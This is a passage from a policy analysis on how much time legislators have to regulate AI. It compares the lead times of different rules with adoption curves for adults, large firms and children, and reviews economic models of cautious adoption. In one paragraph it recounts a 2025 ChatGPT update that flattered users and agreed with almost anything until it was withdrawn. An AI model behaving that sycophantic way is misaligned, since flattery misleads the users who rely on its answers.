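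The administration met its 1 August deadline, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), but it didn't disclose the framework's contents or which companies had seen it. It hadn't published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Around the start of November, it refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

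On paper, the lead time was two months from the order, or about four from the announcement of Mythos. But the framework may not be binding. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that it couldn't have without a law from Congress or an existing statutory power.

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad release 12 days later. The Center for American Progress considers this de facto licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, such as its defense contracts, so the size of that effect is uncertain. An analyst who waited for an official start date would have missed a rule that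 OpenAI was already following.

### Companies' own rules

Technically, companies can change a default almost at once. On the evening of 12 June, new Claude sessions moved to the user's chosen default model or to an older one, Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software got error messages and had to change their code, and how quickly they could do so depended on their own programmers.

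OpenAI acted similarly fast in April 2025. It updated the model behind ChatGPT on 25 April, users complained that the chatbot now flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and the company started withdrawing the update three days later. Users noticed the problem within days because everyone could see it. A default that harms people slowly, such as one that makes a lonely teenager more dependent on a chatbot, could take much longer to draw complaints.

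Age checks take longer, since a company has to work out who is a child and what to do about mistakes. In September 2025 OpenAI said it was building a system that estimates from a user's behavior whether that person is under 18, and it began the rollout four months later, in January 2026. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for minors by 25 November. Both companies had faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The lawsuits against Character.AI had begun a year before its announcement, so the company took about 12 months to decide on the change and one month to make it.

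Formal safety policies change more slowly than defaults. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and a full revision 13 months later. OpenAI revised its policy after 16 months (December 2023 to April 2025) and Google DeepMind after nine (May 2024 to February 2025). These intervals are upper limits on how long a revision has to take, because a company can amend its policy at any time.

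A company can also loosen its policy as easily as tighten it. Under the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A regulator who counts a company policy as a rule with a short lead time should therefore ask what would keep it in place.

An agreement between competitors would reduce the pressure on companies to loosen their policies, but reaching one takes longer than changing a single company's policy. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

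Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and can add abilities without improving its predictions of text.

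The proposal received a detailed reply in four days, which is fast, but it is still being drafted. The companies haven't settled on a measure, and they would then need to agree on the limits, who checks them and what happens to a company that breaks one. Competitors who restrict output together may also need assurances under competition law. Nobody can yet say how long an agreement would take, and the quick reply doesn't mean it will come soon.

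### How widely people used earlier technologies when rules came

People in policy debates often claim that rules for AI are arriving unusually late or unusually early. One way to test this is to compare the share of people using AI when its main rules arrive with the share who used earlier technologies when theirs did.

| Technology | Mass launch | Main rule | Years between | Share of users at that date | Source of the share |
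|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, US | 1882 | State commissions in New York and Wisconsin, 1907 | 25 | 8% of homes | Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* |
| Cars, US | 1908, Ford Model T | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | 58 | About 81% of households | Interpolated from census counts of 78.5% in 1960 and 82.5% in 1970 |
| Internet, US | 1995 | Telecommunications Act, 1996 | 1 | 16% of people | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) |
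| Internet, US | 1995 | Children's privacy and digital copyright laws, 1998 | 3 | 30% of people | ITU |
| Internet, EU | 1995 | GDPR, applied in 2018 | 23 | 89% of households | Eurostat, the EU's statistics office |
| Generative AI | 2022 | EU AI Act, in force in 2024 | Under 2 | 44.6% of Americans aged 18–64 | Real-Time Population Survey |

The AI Act came early by elapsed time, since only the American internet laws followed a launch about as quickly, but it falls in the middle by share of users. The Act's row is the least reliable because it pairs a European law with an American adoption rate, and Europe's rate was probably lower. The Act's high-risk duties will start five years after ChatGPT's release, when a larger share of people will be using generative AI.

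The table can't prove that rules generally come late, because the result depends on which rule counts as "main". Massachusetts put electric companies under a state board in 1887, when almost no home had electricity, but Congress didn't regulate the industry nationally until 1935, when about two-thirds of homes had it. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, seven years before the Model T. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which Just Security treats as the start of the EU's attempts to use data protection law against misuse of automated processing. Choosing the directive would make the latest row in the table the earliest, because the ITU estimates that fewer than 2 percent of people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom used the internet in 1995.

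The rules also had different purposes. The state commissions controlled the prices of local monopolies, the 1966 act made cars safer, and the Telecommunications Act mostly opened phone and cable markets to competition. A late safety rule isn't comparable with an early price rule, even when the share of users is the same.

A rule can work even when a large share of people already use the technology. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. Better roads and medical care explain part of the drop, but new safety standards also helped, because carmakers could build them into each year's models as drivers gradually replaced their old cars.

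A low share also does not mean that a rule succeeded, because an early rule can be struck down or become hard to change. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 included a ban on indecent material online, which the Supreme Court struck down 16 months later. Section 230, another part of the act, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It survived, a large industry grew up relying on it, and Congress has found it very hard to change.

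### Lead times by instrument

The figures below are starting points for an estimate. Most are measured from a public proposal or announcement, so an estimate for a government with no draft yet also needs to include time for noticing the issue and drafting rules, which took 14 months for the AI Act. Enforcement takes additional time.

The examples are also biased toward speed because they give times only for rules that were completed. The Center for American Progress mentions two recent bills in Congress on the most advanced AI models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. If they never pass, they will have no final lead time to include in the comparison.

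| Instrument | Example | Counted from | Months until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a default setting | OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update, 2025 | Release of the update | Under 1 |
| Order under an existing power | Export controls on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Announcement of Mythos | 2 at most, and hours after the letter |
| Company age check | Character.AI and ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Company's announcement | 1 to 4 |
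| Voluntary government framework | US access to models before release, 2026 | Executive order | 2 to finish, with unknown effect |
| Ban added to a bill already in progress | EU ban on nudification apps, 2026 | Council's amendment | 9 |
| Revision of a company safety policy | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023–25 | Previous version | 9 to 16 at most |
| National law on one practice | Australia's social media age limit, 2024–25, and the US children's privacy law, 1998–2000 | Introduction of the bill | 13 to 21 |
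| Comprehensive EU regulation | GDPR and the AI Act's high-risk duties | Commission's proposal | 76 to 87 |
| Agreement between AI companies | Proposed limits on capability, 2026 | OpenAI's proposal | No agreement yet |

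## Calculating the time left in three worked cases

The three calculations below apply the window formula, with 5 December 2026 as today's date and windows in years. There are nine survey waves on general use by American adults and two on agents in large firms, but no comparable waves on children's use of AI companions.

### General use by American adults

No rule targets generative AI as a whole, but people who speak of "the window" for AI are usually thinking of overall adoption. Bick and colleagues estimate that 44.6 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024 and 60.8 percent in August 2026. Suppose a legislature decides that general use becomes locked in when 80 percent of these adults are users. That figure stands for "nearly everyone" and doesn't come from research on lock-in, and the choice of threshold greatly affects the estimate of the time left.

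With a ceiling of 100 percent, the logistic curve through those two waves reaches 80 percent around the end of June 2029. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will have taken 79 months, or 6.6 years, from proposal to application. For a law that slow:

latest start date = end of June 2029 − 79 months = end of November 2022

window = end of November 2022 − 5 December 2026 = −4.0 years

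Legislators would have had to propose the law in the week OpenAI released ChatGPT. If we include the 14 months the Commission spent noticing the problem and drafting, they would have had to begin in September 2021. A law that takes one year would have to be started by the end of June 2028, which leaves 1.6 years to start it.

The low and high answers come from moving the August 2026 rate by two points, roughly the survey's margin of error.

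| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in August 2026 | 62.8% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Closing date | December 2028 | June 2029 | March 2030 |
| Window, lead time of 6.6 years | −4.6 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Window, lead time of 1 year | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The survey error does not change whether a law arrives early or late in any of the cases. A law that takes as long as the AI Act arrives at least three years late, and one that takes a year still arrives at least a year early.

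A comparable law proposed today would apply in July 2033, when, on the same curve, about 94 percent of adults would be using generative AI. The AI Act's stand-alone duties apply earlier, in December 2027, because the Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed. That is a year and a half before the closing date for American adults.

If the legislature instead puts the closing point at 50 percent, it needs no forecast, because use passed that level around March 2025. To meet that date, it would have had to start the slow law by August 2018 and the fast one by March 2024, so the time left is negative for both.

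With a ceiling of 75 percent, the curve never reaches 80 percent, so there is no closing date to put into the formula. The legislature can instead set the threshold at 80 percent of the ceiling. That is 60 percent of adults, which the fitted curve passed in mid-2026. The Bass curve without imitation has a ceiling of 67 percent, which makes the threshold 53.6 percent, and use passed that in mid-2025.

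| Closing point | Closing date | Window, 6.6-year law | Window, 1-year law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of adults, ceiling 100% | Mid-2029 | −4.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% of adults | March 2025 | −8.3 | −2.7 |
| 80% of adults, ceiling 75% | Never | No deadline | No deadline |
| 80% of a 75% ceiling | Mid-2026 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| 80% of a 67% ceiling | Mid-2025 | −8.0 | −2.4 |

A lower ceiling therefore either removes the deadline or brings it forward by three or four years, depending only on how the legislature words the threshold. The right wording depends on what causes the lock-in. A bank will keep its telephone line open as long as a quarter of its customers refuse to use a chatbot, so for that practice the share of all adults matters. People who will never use AI don't influence conventions among users, such as the file formats their tools share, so the share of the ceiling is the better measure for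 those.

### Agents in large firms

In McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40 percent of respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent the year before. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the two large-firm figures, 27 and 40 percent, have log-odds of ln(27/73) = −0.995 and ln(40/60) = −0.405. If the surveys were a year apart, the growth rate is 0.59 a year, and large firms reach 50 percent in early 2027 and 80 percent around mid-2029.

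The earlier survey ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and the later one from 4 May to 8 June 2026, so they were a little over ten months apart rather than a year. Using the actual gap raises the growth rate to 0.69 a year and brings both dates forward, to the end of December 2026 for 50 percent and the start of 2029 for 80 percent.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. The 2026 figure for large organizations comes from 595 people, which gives a margin of about four points either way. If the 2025 group was about as large, the true rise could be anywhere from 8 to 18 points instead of 13. The fit doesn't show this uncertainty, because a curve fitted to two points passes exactly through both.

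Suppose the rule requires large firms to keep a record of what each agent did and who authorized it. National laws on a single practice have taken 13 to 21 months from bill to application, so the middle column uses 17.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise between the surveys | 18 points | 13 points | 8 points |
| Lead time | 21 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| Closing date at 50% | September 2026 | End of December 2026 | August 2027 |
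| Window | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Closing date at 80% | February 2028 | Start of 2029 | November 2030 |
| Window | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

If record-keeping becomes hard to impose once half of large firms are scaling agents, the law is already late in every column. If it becomes hard to impose only at 80 percent, the law ranges from six months late to almost three years early. Even at 80 percent, a law that took as long as the AI Act would be at least two and a half years late.

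The same method gives an absurd result for smaller firms. Their adoption rate didn't change, so the curve has zero growth and never reaches 50 percent. But the 2026 figure comes from 1,035 respondents, and samples of that size could easily miss a rise of three points. A rise from 20.5 to 23.5 percent would put the 50 percent mark in early 2032. One flat year is therefore weak evidence that smaller firms will never take up agents.

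A margin of error doesn't reflect two weaknesses of the survey: it counts respondents rather than firms, and the people who answered changed. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* puts the 2025 sample at 1,993 people in 105 countries, compared with 1,719 in 97 countries in 2026. Only 552 people took part in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues report that these 552 people's answers matched those of the whole sample, which is reassuring. But if 36 percent of them work at large organizations, as in the 2026 sample, that is only about 200 people, too few to estimate the growth rate precisely.

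McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and people who answer its surveys may be more interested in AI than their competitors are. Each respondent has to judge whether a product counts as an agent and when a trial has become "scaling".

The headline rate is also much higher than the rate for any single business function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 percent of organizations of all sizes were scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing, and no function was above 12 percent. A regulator concerned with agents that control factory equipment should start from a figure near 3 percent, and a two-point curve for large firms cannot project it.

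Two other answers in the survey are better indicators of lock-in than the count of firms scaling agents. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents whom McKinsey classes as AI high performers, and a quarter of the other 1,429, said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, which works out to about 28 percent overall. And 32 percent said their organization had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. Such a firm may find it easy to change AI supplier but hard to work without coding agents, since it has no purchased product to fall back on.

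Respondents' predictions don't make up for the missing data. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had.

### Children and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, conversation or emotional support. Surveys of young people's use give very different rates, mostly because their definitions differ. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16 percent for casual conversation. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used a companion.

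Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) falls in between. It reports that 86 percent of Americans aged 9 to 17 use AI, and that 37 percent of those users have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32 percent of all children in the age range and, using the report's breakdown by age, about 38 percent of those aged 13 to 17. Only 13 percent of users, or about one in nine of all children aged 9 to 17, do this at least once a week.

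The international surveys are no easier to combine. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, many of them adults. It found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

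| Survey | Group | What counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Americans aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | Autumn 2025 | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | March 2026 | About 32% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | Published November 2026 | 33% |
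| Insurance Journal | Ages 11–25 in four European countries | Discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot | Early 2026 | Nearly 50% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 13–17 | Used an AI companion | Published July 2025 | Nearly 75% |

No two of these rows can be treated as earlier and later measurements of the same thing. Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey is the first in a planned series, and Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* notes that Pew had never before specifically measured how often teenagers use AI.

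Joining surveys from the same organization doesn't work either. In a Common Sense Media survey from March, 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which presents a different Common Sense Media survey, puts the share at nearly half in October. The apparent fall probably comes from a difference in the questions, because children can't undo having tried a chatbot and the later survey reports use in free time.

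The closest we have to a trend is for an older group, Americans aged 18 to 28. The share of them who had used a chatbot in the past month rose from 58 to 74 percent in a year, according to EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work*. Only 23 percent had used AI as a friend. The fast growth in using chatbots as tools doesn't show that their use for companionship is growing at the same pace.

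The share of American teenagers who use AI companions can't exceed the share who use chatbots, which in March 2026 was 71 percent at ages 13 to 15 and 77 percent at 16 and 17. The 2025 survey put companion use at nearly three-quarters, about the same as chatbot use, so it probably counted a good deal of ordinary chatbot use. The present rate of companion use is therefore between roughly 12 percent and three-quarters, depending on what a rule would cover.

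Calculating the time left from those rates requires a growth rate that nobody has measured. As a deliberately crude substitute, the table draws a straight line from zero at ChatGPT's launch through each survey figure. It assumes that the window closes when half of American teenagers use the technology, and that a national law has a lead time of 17 months.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
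| Definition | Used a companion | Discussed feelings or problems | Emotional support or advice |
| Measured rate | Nearly 75% | About 38% | 12% |
| Closing date | Before mid-2025 | Spring 2027 | 2034 |
| Window | Below −2.8 | −1.1 | 6.4 |

The useful result is the spread of more than nine years between definitions, since the straight lines are not forecasts. A legislature can't calculate a window for "AI companions" until it decides which conduct it means. In the middle column, a company's age check, with a lead time of one to four months, would arrive almost exactly on time.

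**Year groups** give a somewhat firmer estimate. Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 36 percent of nine-year-olds, 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. If today's nine-year-olds follow the older children, half of them will have used one by about spring 2028. For a national law to apply before then, work on it would have to start by July 2026 with a lead time of 21 months, or by March 2027 with a lead time of 13 months. The windows are −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 years for lead times of 21, 17 and 13 months. Companion use must come later than first use of any chatbot, so there is probably more time, unless children are starting younger each year.

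This age pattern also means that a late rule can still help, because everyone now aged 9 to 17 will have left that age range within nine years. A rule that takes effect in 2030 comes too late for most of today's 13-year-olds, who will be nearly adults, but in time for today's five-year-olds, who haven't formed their habits yet. By then, however, the industry serving them may be harder to change.

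Lock-in among children also appears weaker than the user numbers suggest. In the March survey, 20 percent of AI users, or about 17 percent of all children, said a month without it would be hard. The share was 42 percent among daily users. Only 5 percent of children would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings. In the later survey, 4 percent named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Children may underestimate how much they would miss it, but these answers are better evidence of how hard it would be to stop than the share who have ever tried a chatbot.

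The surveys can't show how much harm a rule would prevent. In March, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may seek out AI, or AI may make children lonelier, and Gallup's researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Common Sense Media plans to repeat its AI survey with new groups of children. If it does so every spring, it will have two results in 2027, which, like McKinsey's two, are too few to test whether growth is steady. A third result in 2028 would make that test possible.

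### Which inputs move the answer most

The next table shows how much each input changes the window when the others stay at their middle values. For both practices, the starting point is 80 percent of the group and a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Input | Change | General use | Agents in large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 1 year or 6.6 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Threshold | 50% or 80% | 4.3 years | 2.0 years |
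| Ceiling, with the threshold as a share of it | 75% or 100% | 3.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Survey error | As in the tables above | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Fitting choices | All nine waves or two; ten months or a year between surveys | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

For children and AI companions, the definition of use matters more than any other input. In the other two cases, the ceiling on adoption matters most if the threshold is a share of the whole population, because there is no closing date if the ceiling is below the threshold. Otherwise lead time matters most, and it is the only input in the table that a government can change.

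Better surveys would therefore help most with agents, where sampling error changes the estimate of the time left more than the choice of threshold does. For general use, a perfect survey would remove little more than a year of uncertainty, and the choice between two defensible thresholds would still leave more than four years.

### Common errors

The most common error is to quote one window for everything. Even for general use alone, the window is −4.0 years or 1.6 years, depending on the law. Another error is to treat user counts as a measure of lock-in. Two-thirds of American children have used a chatbot, but about one in six would find it hard to go a month without AI. A third error is to leave out the lead time, which makes a closing date in mid-2029 look far off, although a law as slow as the AI Act would already be four years late.

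The worse the data, the easier it is to give a date that is too precise. The two McKinsey figures give a closing date to the day, but sampling error alone produces a range of almost three years. The date for general use can be given to the nearest half-year, while the date for agents is better given as a range of whole years. For children's use of companions, the analyst should state the definition used and give no single date.

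### A template for newer data

For two readings A₁ and A₂ at dates t₁ and t₂, and a ceiling K, define L(x) = ln(x / (K − x)). Then:

growth rate r = (L(A₂) − L(A₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

closing date = t₂ + (L(threshold) − L(A₂)) / r

window = closing date − lead time − today

1. Name the practice, the group and the rule. Use a survey question about that practice if one exists.
2. Write down the threshold and the reason for it. Say whether it is a share of everyone or of the ceiling.
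3. Take readings from one series with unchanged wording, and use the actual dates of the fieldwork. With three or more readings, fit a line through all the values of L instead of using two.
4. Repeat the calculation with at least two ceilings. If the threshold is at or above a ceiling, record "never" for that one.
5. Choose the shortest, middle and longest lead times of comparable rules, all counted from the same stage.
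6. For the low answer, subtract the longest lead time from the earliest closing date. For the high answer, subtract the shortest from the latest.
7. If r is zero or negative, or only one reading exists, don't report a closing date from the curve. Give the present rate, its limits and the date of the next survey.
8. Work out in advance which new reading would change the sign of the window.

If a November 2026 wave of the adult survey shows 63 percent, the closing date stays at about mid-2029, using August 2024 as the other reading and a ceiling of 100 percent. If the wave shows 59 percent, the date moves to late 2030. In both cases, the 6.6-year law would still be at least two and a half years late, and the one-year law would still have time.

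## Deciding whether to act early or wait

A short window is a reason to decide soon, but it doesn't show that a rule would help. On the middle estimate in the last section, a legislature that wanted large firms to keep records of what their agents do needed to start in mid-2025 to have a rule in force before half of those firms were scaling agents. Only about a quarter were doing so then, and few people had seen an agent fail in a way that better records would have explained, so lawmakers could easily have required the wrong records.

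The choice therefore depends on how much harm would come from acting too early and how much from waiting too long. Since 2023, economists have built several models of this choice, mostly to work out how fast a society should let a risky technology spread. Their recommendations range from decades of caution to immediate full use.

### When waiting teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage each year, and the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Some sectors will be unable to switch back; their example is secondary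 schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy for society is to switch a sector when:

N − O > p × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (d − 1) × N / (ρ − g₁)]

O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, so the left side is the gain from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, where p is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket adds up what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old technology's output plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces. Damage is d times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are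 the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

The paper's numerical example assumes that p starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times output, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Applying the condition year by year gives the adoption path. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

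| Years from the start | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, growth of 2.6% | Sectors that should have switched, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

Faster growth slows adoption here because it makes being stuck with a harmful technology much worse. A net loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about $71 at 2.6 percent growth and $500 at 3.8 percent. With faster growth, most of the technology's benefits also lie further in the future, so a few years' delay costs relatively little.

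This result depends heavily on the discount rate being barely above the growth rate. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the same condition gives full adoption after about 31 years with slower growth and 24 years with faster growth, so the paradox disappears. It also disappears if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The finding that adoption should be gradual when some of it can't be undone and people learn more over time is more robust.

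Private firms would move much faster, because they count only part of the damage they cause. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each firm counts the square root of that damage. With growth of 2.6 percent, 92 percent of sectors would then have switched by year 30, though only 29 percent should have. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, because disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for a democracy.

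### When only use teaches

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) objects that this model assumes "lab learning", meaning that society can discover harms without using the technology. Disruption to schools or job losses may show up only after many people use AI, in which case society learns nothing about them from a delay. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, explains that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it.

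Gans's model has two periods. Adoption, x, is a share between 0 and 1. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, causes damage d. The technology is harmful with probability p, and if it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x. Benefits and damage in the second period count δ times as much as in the first.

Take b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, and suppose first that adoption can be undone. Full adoption is worth:

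(b − pd) + δ(1 − p)b

At a 45 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.35 on average in the first period (1 − 0.45 × 3). But use in that period shows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, everyone stops using it, and if it is safe, the second period is worth 0.9. The 55 percent chance of that adds 0.495, for a total of 0.145. Not using the technology is worth zero, so full adoption is better, even though it is expected to do more harm than good at first.

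If adoption can't be undone, a harmful technology causes a further net damage of 2 in the second period. That lowers the value of full adoption from 0.145 to −0.665. No smaller share has a value above zero, so the best policy is not to adopt at all.

With an irreversible technology and a lower chance of harm, the best policy can be to adopt in part. As long as an absence of bad news would lead to full adoption later, the value of adopting a share x is:

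(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of discovering the harm before everyone has adopted. If the technology is harmful and a share x of the population uses it, the chance of discovering the harm is x, and the discovery protects only the 1 − x who haven't adopted. The best share to adopt in the first period is ½ + (b − pd) / (2δp(d − b)). At a 30 percent chance of harm, the best share is 59 percent, which is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption and 0.09 for waiting until the second period to adopt.

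| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% |

In the reversible case, full adoption has a value of zero when the probability of harm is p = (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), or 48.7 percent. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise this threshold to 90.5 percent. That can't be right, because the draft's own payoffs give full adoption a value of −0.44 at a 60 percent chance of harm.

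The draft's formulas for the irreversible case have similar slips. At a 30 percent chance of harm, they give a best share of 77 percent, but a share of 59 percent is worth more. They also allow some adoption up to a 42.4 percent chance of harm, while comparing the payoffs with zero gives a limit of about 37.5 percent.

These corrections don't change the argument. In the published article, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) concludes that learning through use generally favors faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. The corrected thresholds of 48.7 and 37.5 percent are consistent with that conclusion, but it depends on use being the only way to learn about harms. If laboratory testing could show in the first period whether the technology is harmful, waiting would be worth 0.495 at a 45 percent chance of harm,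 more than three times the value of immediate full adoption.

### Testing on a few people before release

A limited test combines the two kinds of learning. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, and a regulator who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

Taxes work badly in this situation. If the government charges developers for damage after it happens, a developer who is sure there will be no damage expects to pay nothing and releases the product. If the government charges in advance, it has to charge optimistic developers more, which gives them a reason to pretend to be worried.

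Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage policy that doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator allows full release if the expected harm is small enough, and otherwise requires a test with a capped number of users. After the test, it either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

An invented example shows how to choose the cap on test users. Suppose each test user adds $1 of expected net harm, and deciding with good test results would be worth one cent for each of the 100 million people who might use the product later, or $1 million in total. A test on one million people is certain to produce those results, and a smaller test succeeds with a probability equal to the square root of its share of one million. Testing 250,000 people then causes $250,000 of expected net harm and has a 50 percent chance of producing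 the results, for an expected net gain of $250,000. Testing the full million would cause $1 million of expected net harm, leaving no net gain.

Anthropic has already done something close to this without being legally required to. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, to learn about the model's risks before wider use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the idea from one test to a series of caps. In their model, people learn about the technology both by waiting and by using it, and no one can reverse its growth. The regulator limits how far the technology may spread in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result across everything a firm might know or want. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.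 However, it may not give the best average result, and it depends on a regulator that can count users and enforce the cap.

Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the harm itself, for example through safety research or new institutions. In Gans's model, if adoption can't be reversed and the chance of harm is 45 percent, cutting the damage from 3 to 2 would raise the best level of adoption from zero to 62 percent.

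### Which assumptions fit AI

How people learn about a harm depends on the harm. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability before release, which supports Acemoglu and Lensman's argument. The effects on schools support Gans's argument, since he notes that laboratory tests can detect the direct effects of AI but not how teachers and students adjust to it over several years.

But regulators don't always learn about harms by letting people use a technology, either. Surveys still can't show, for example, whether chatbots make children lonelier. Gans's example, in which full adoption is the best policy despite a 45 percent chance of harm, assumes that a period of full use is certain to expose any harm. If the chance of exposing it were below about 82 percent, the best policy in that example would be no adoption. A regulator who lets a practice spread to learn about it therefore has to fund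 studies that can find the harm.

Practices also differ in how easily people can undo them, from using an AI model that programmers can swap within weeks to publishing model weights that nobody can recall. Gans considers only the two extremes, but the same payoffs also cover the cases in between. With a 45 percent chance of harm, full adoption stops being worthwhile once the chance that people can't undo it exceeds 18 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this chance is 50 percent. Neither they nor Gans estimate it from data, so a regulator needs evidence about how easily people can undo the particular practice.

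Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release too simply to settle such cases. In their version only the first period matters, so a test has no value and the regulator must allow or forbid the product at once. In Gans's model, partial adoption can still be worthwhile, as long as the people who haven't adopted can stay out.

The third assumption is about who pays for the harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) concludes that making companies liable for damage often works better than restricting a technology early, because companies take possible harm into account when they choose what to develop. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, liability fails when developers underestimate the risk, when the damage exceeds what they can pay, or when nobody can trace the damage to a particular product. They also report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims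 from corporate policies.

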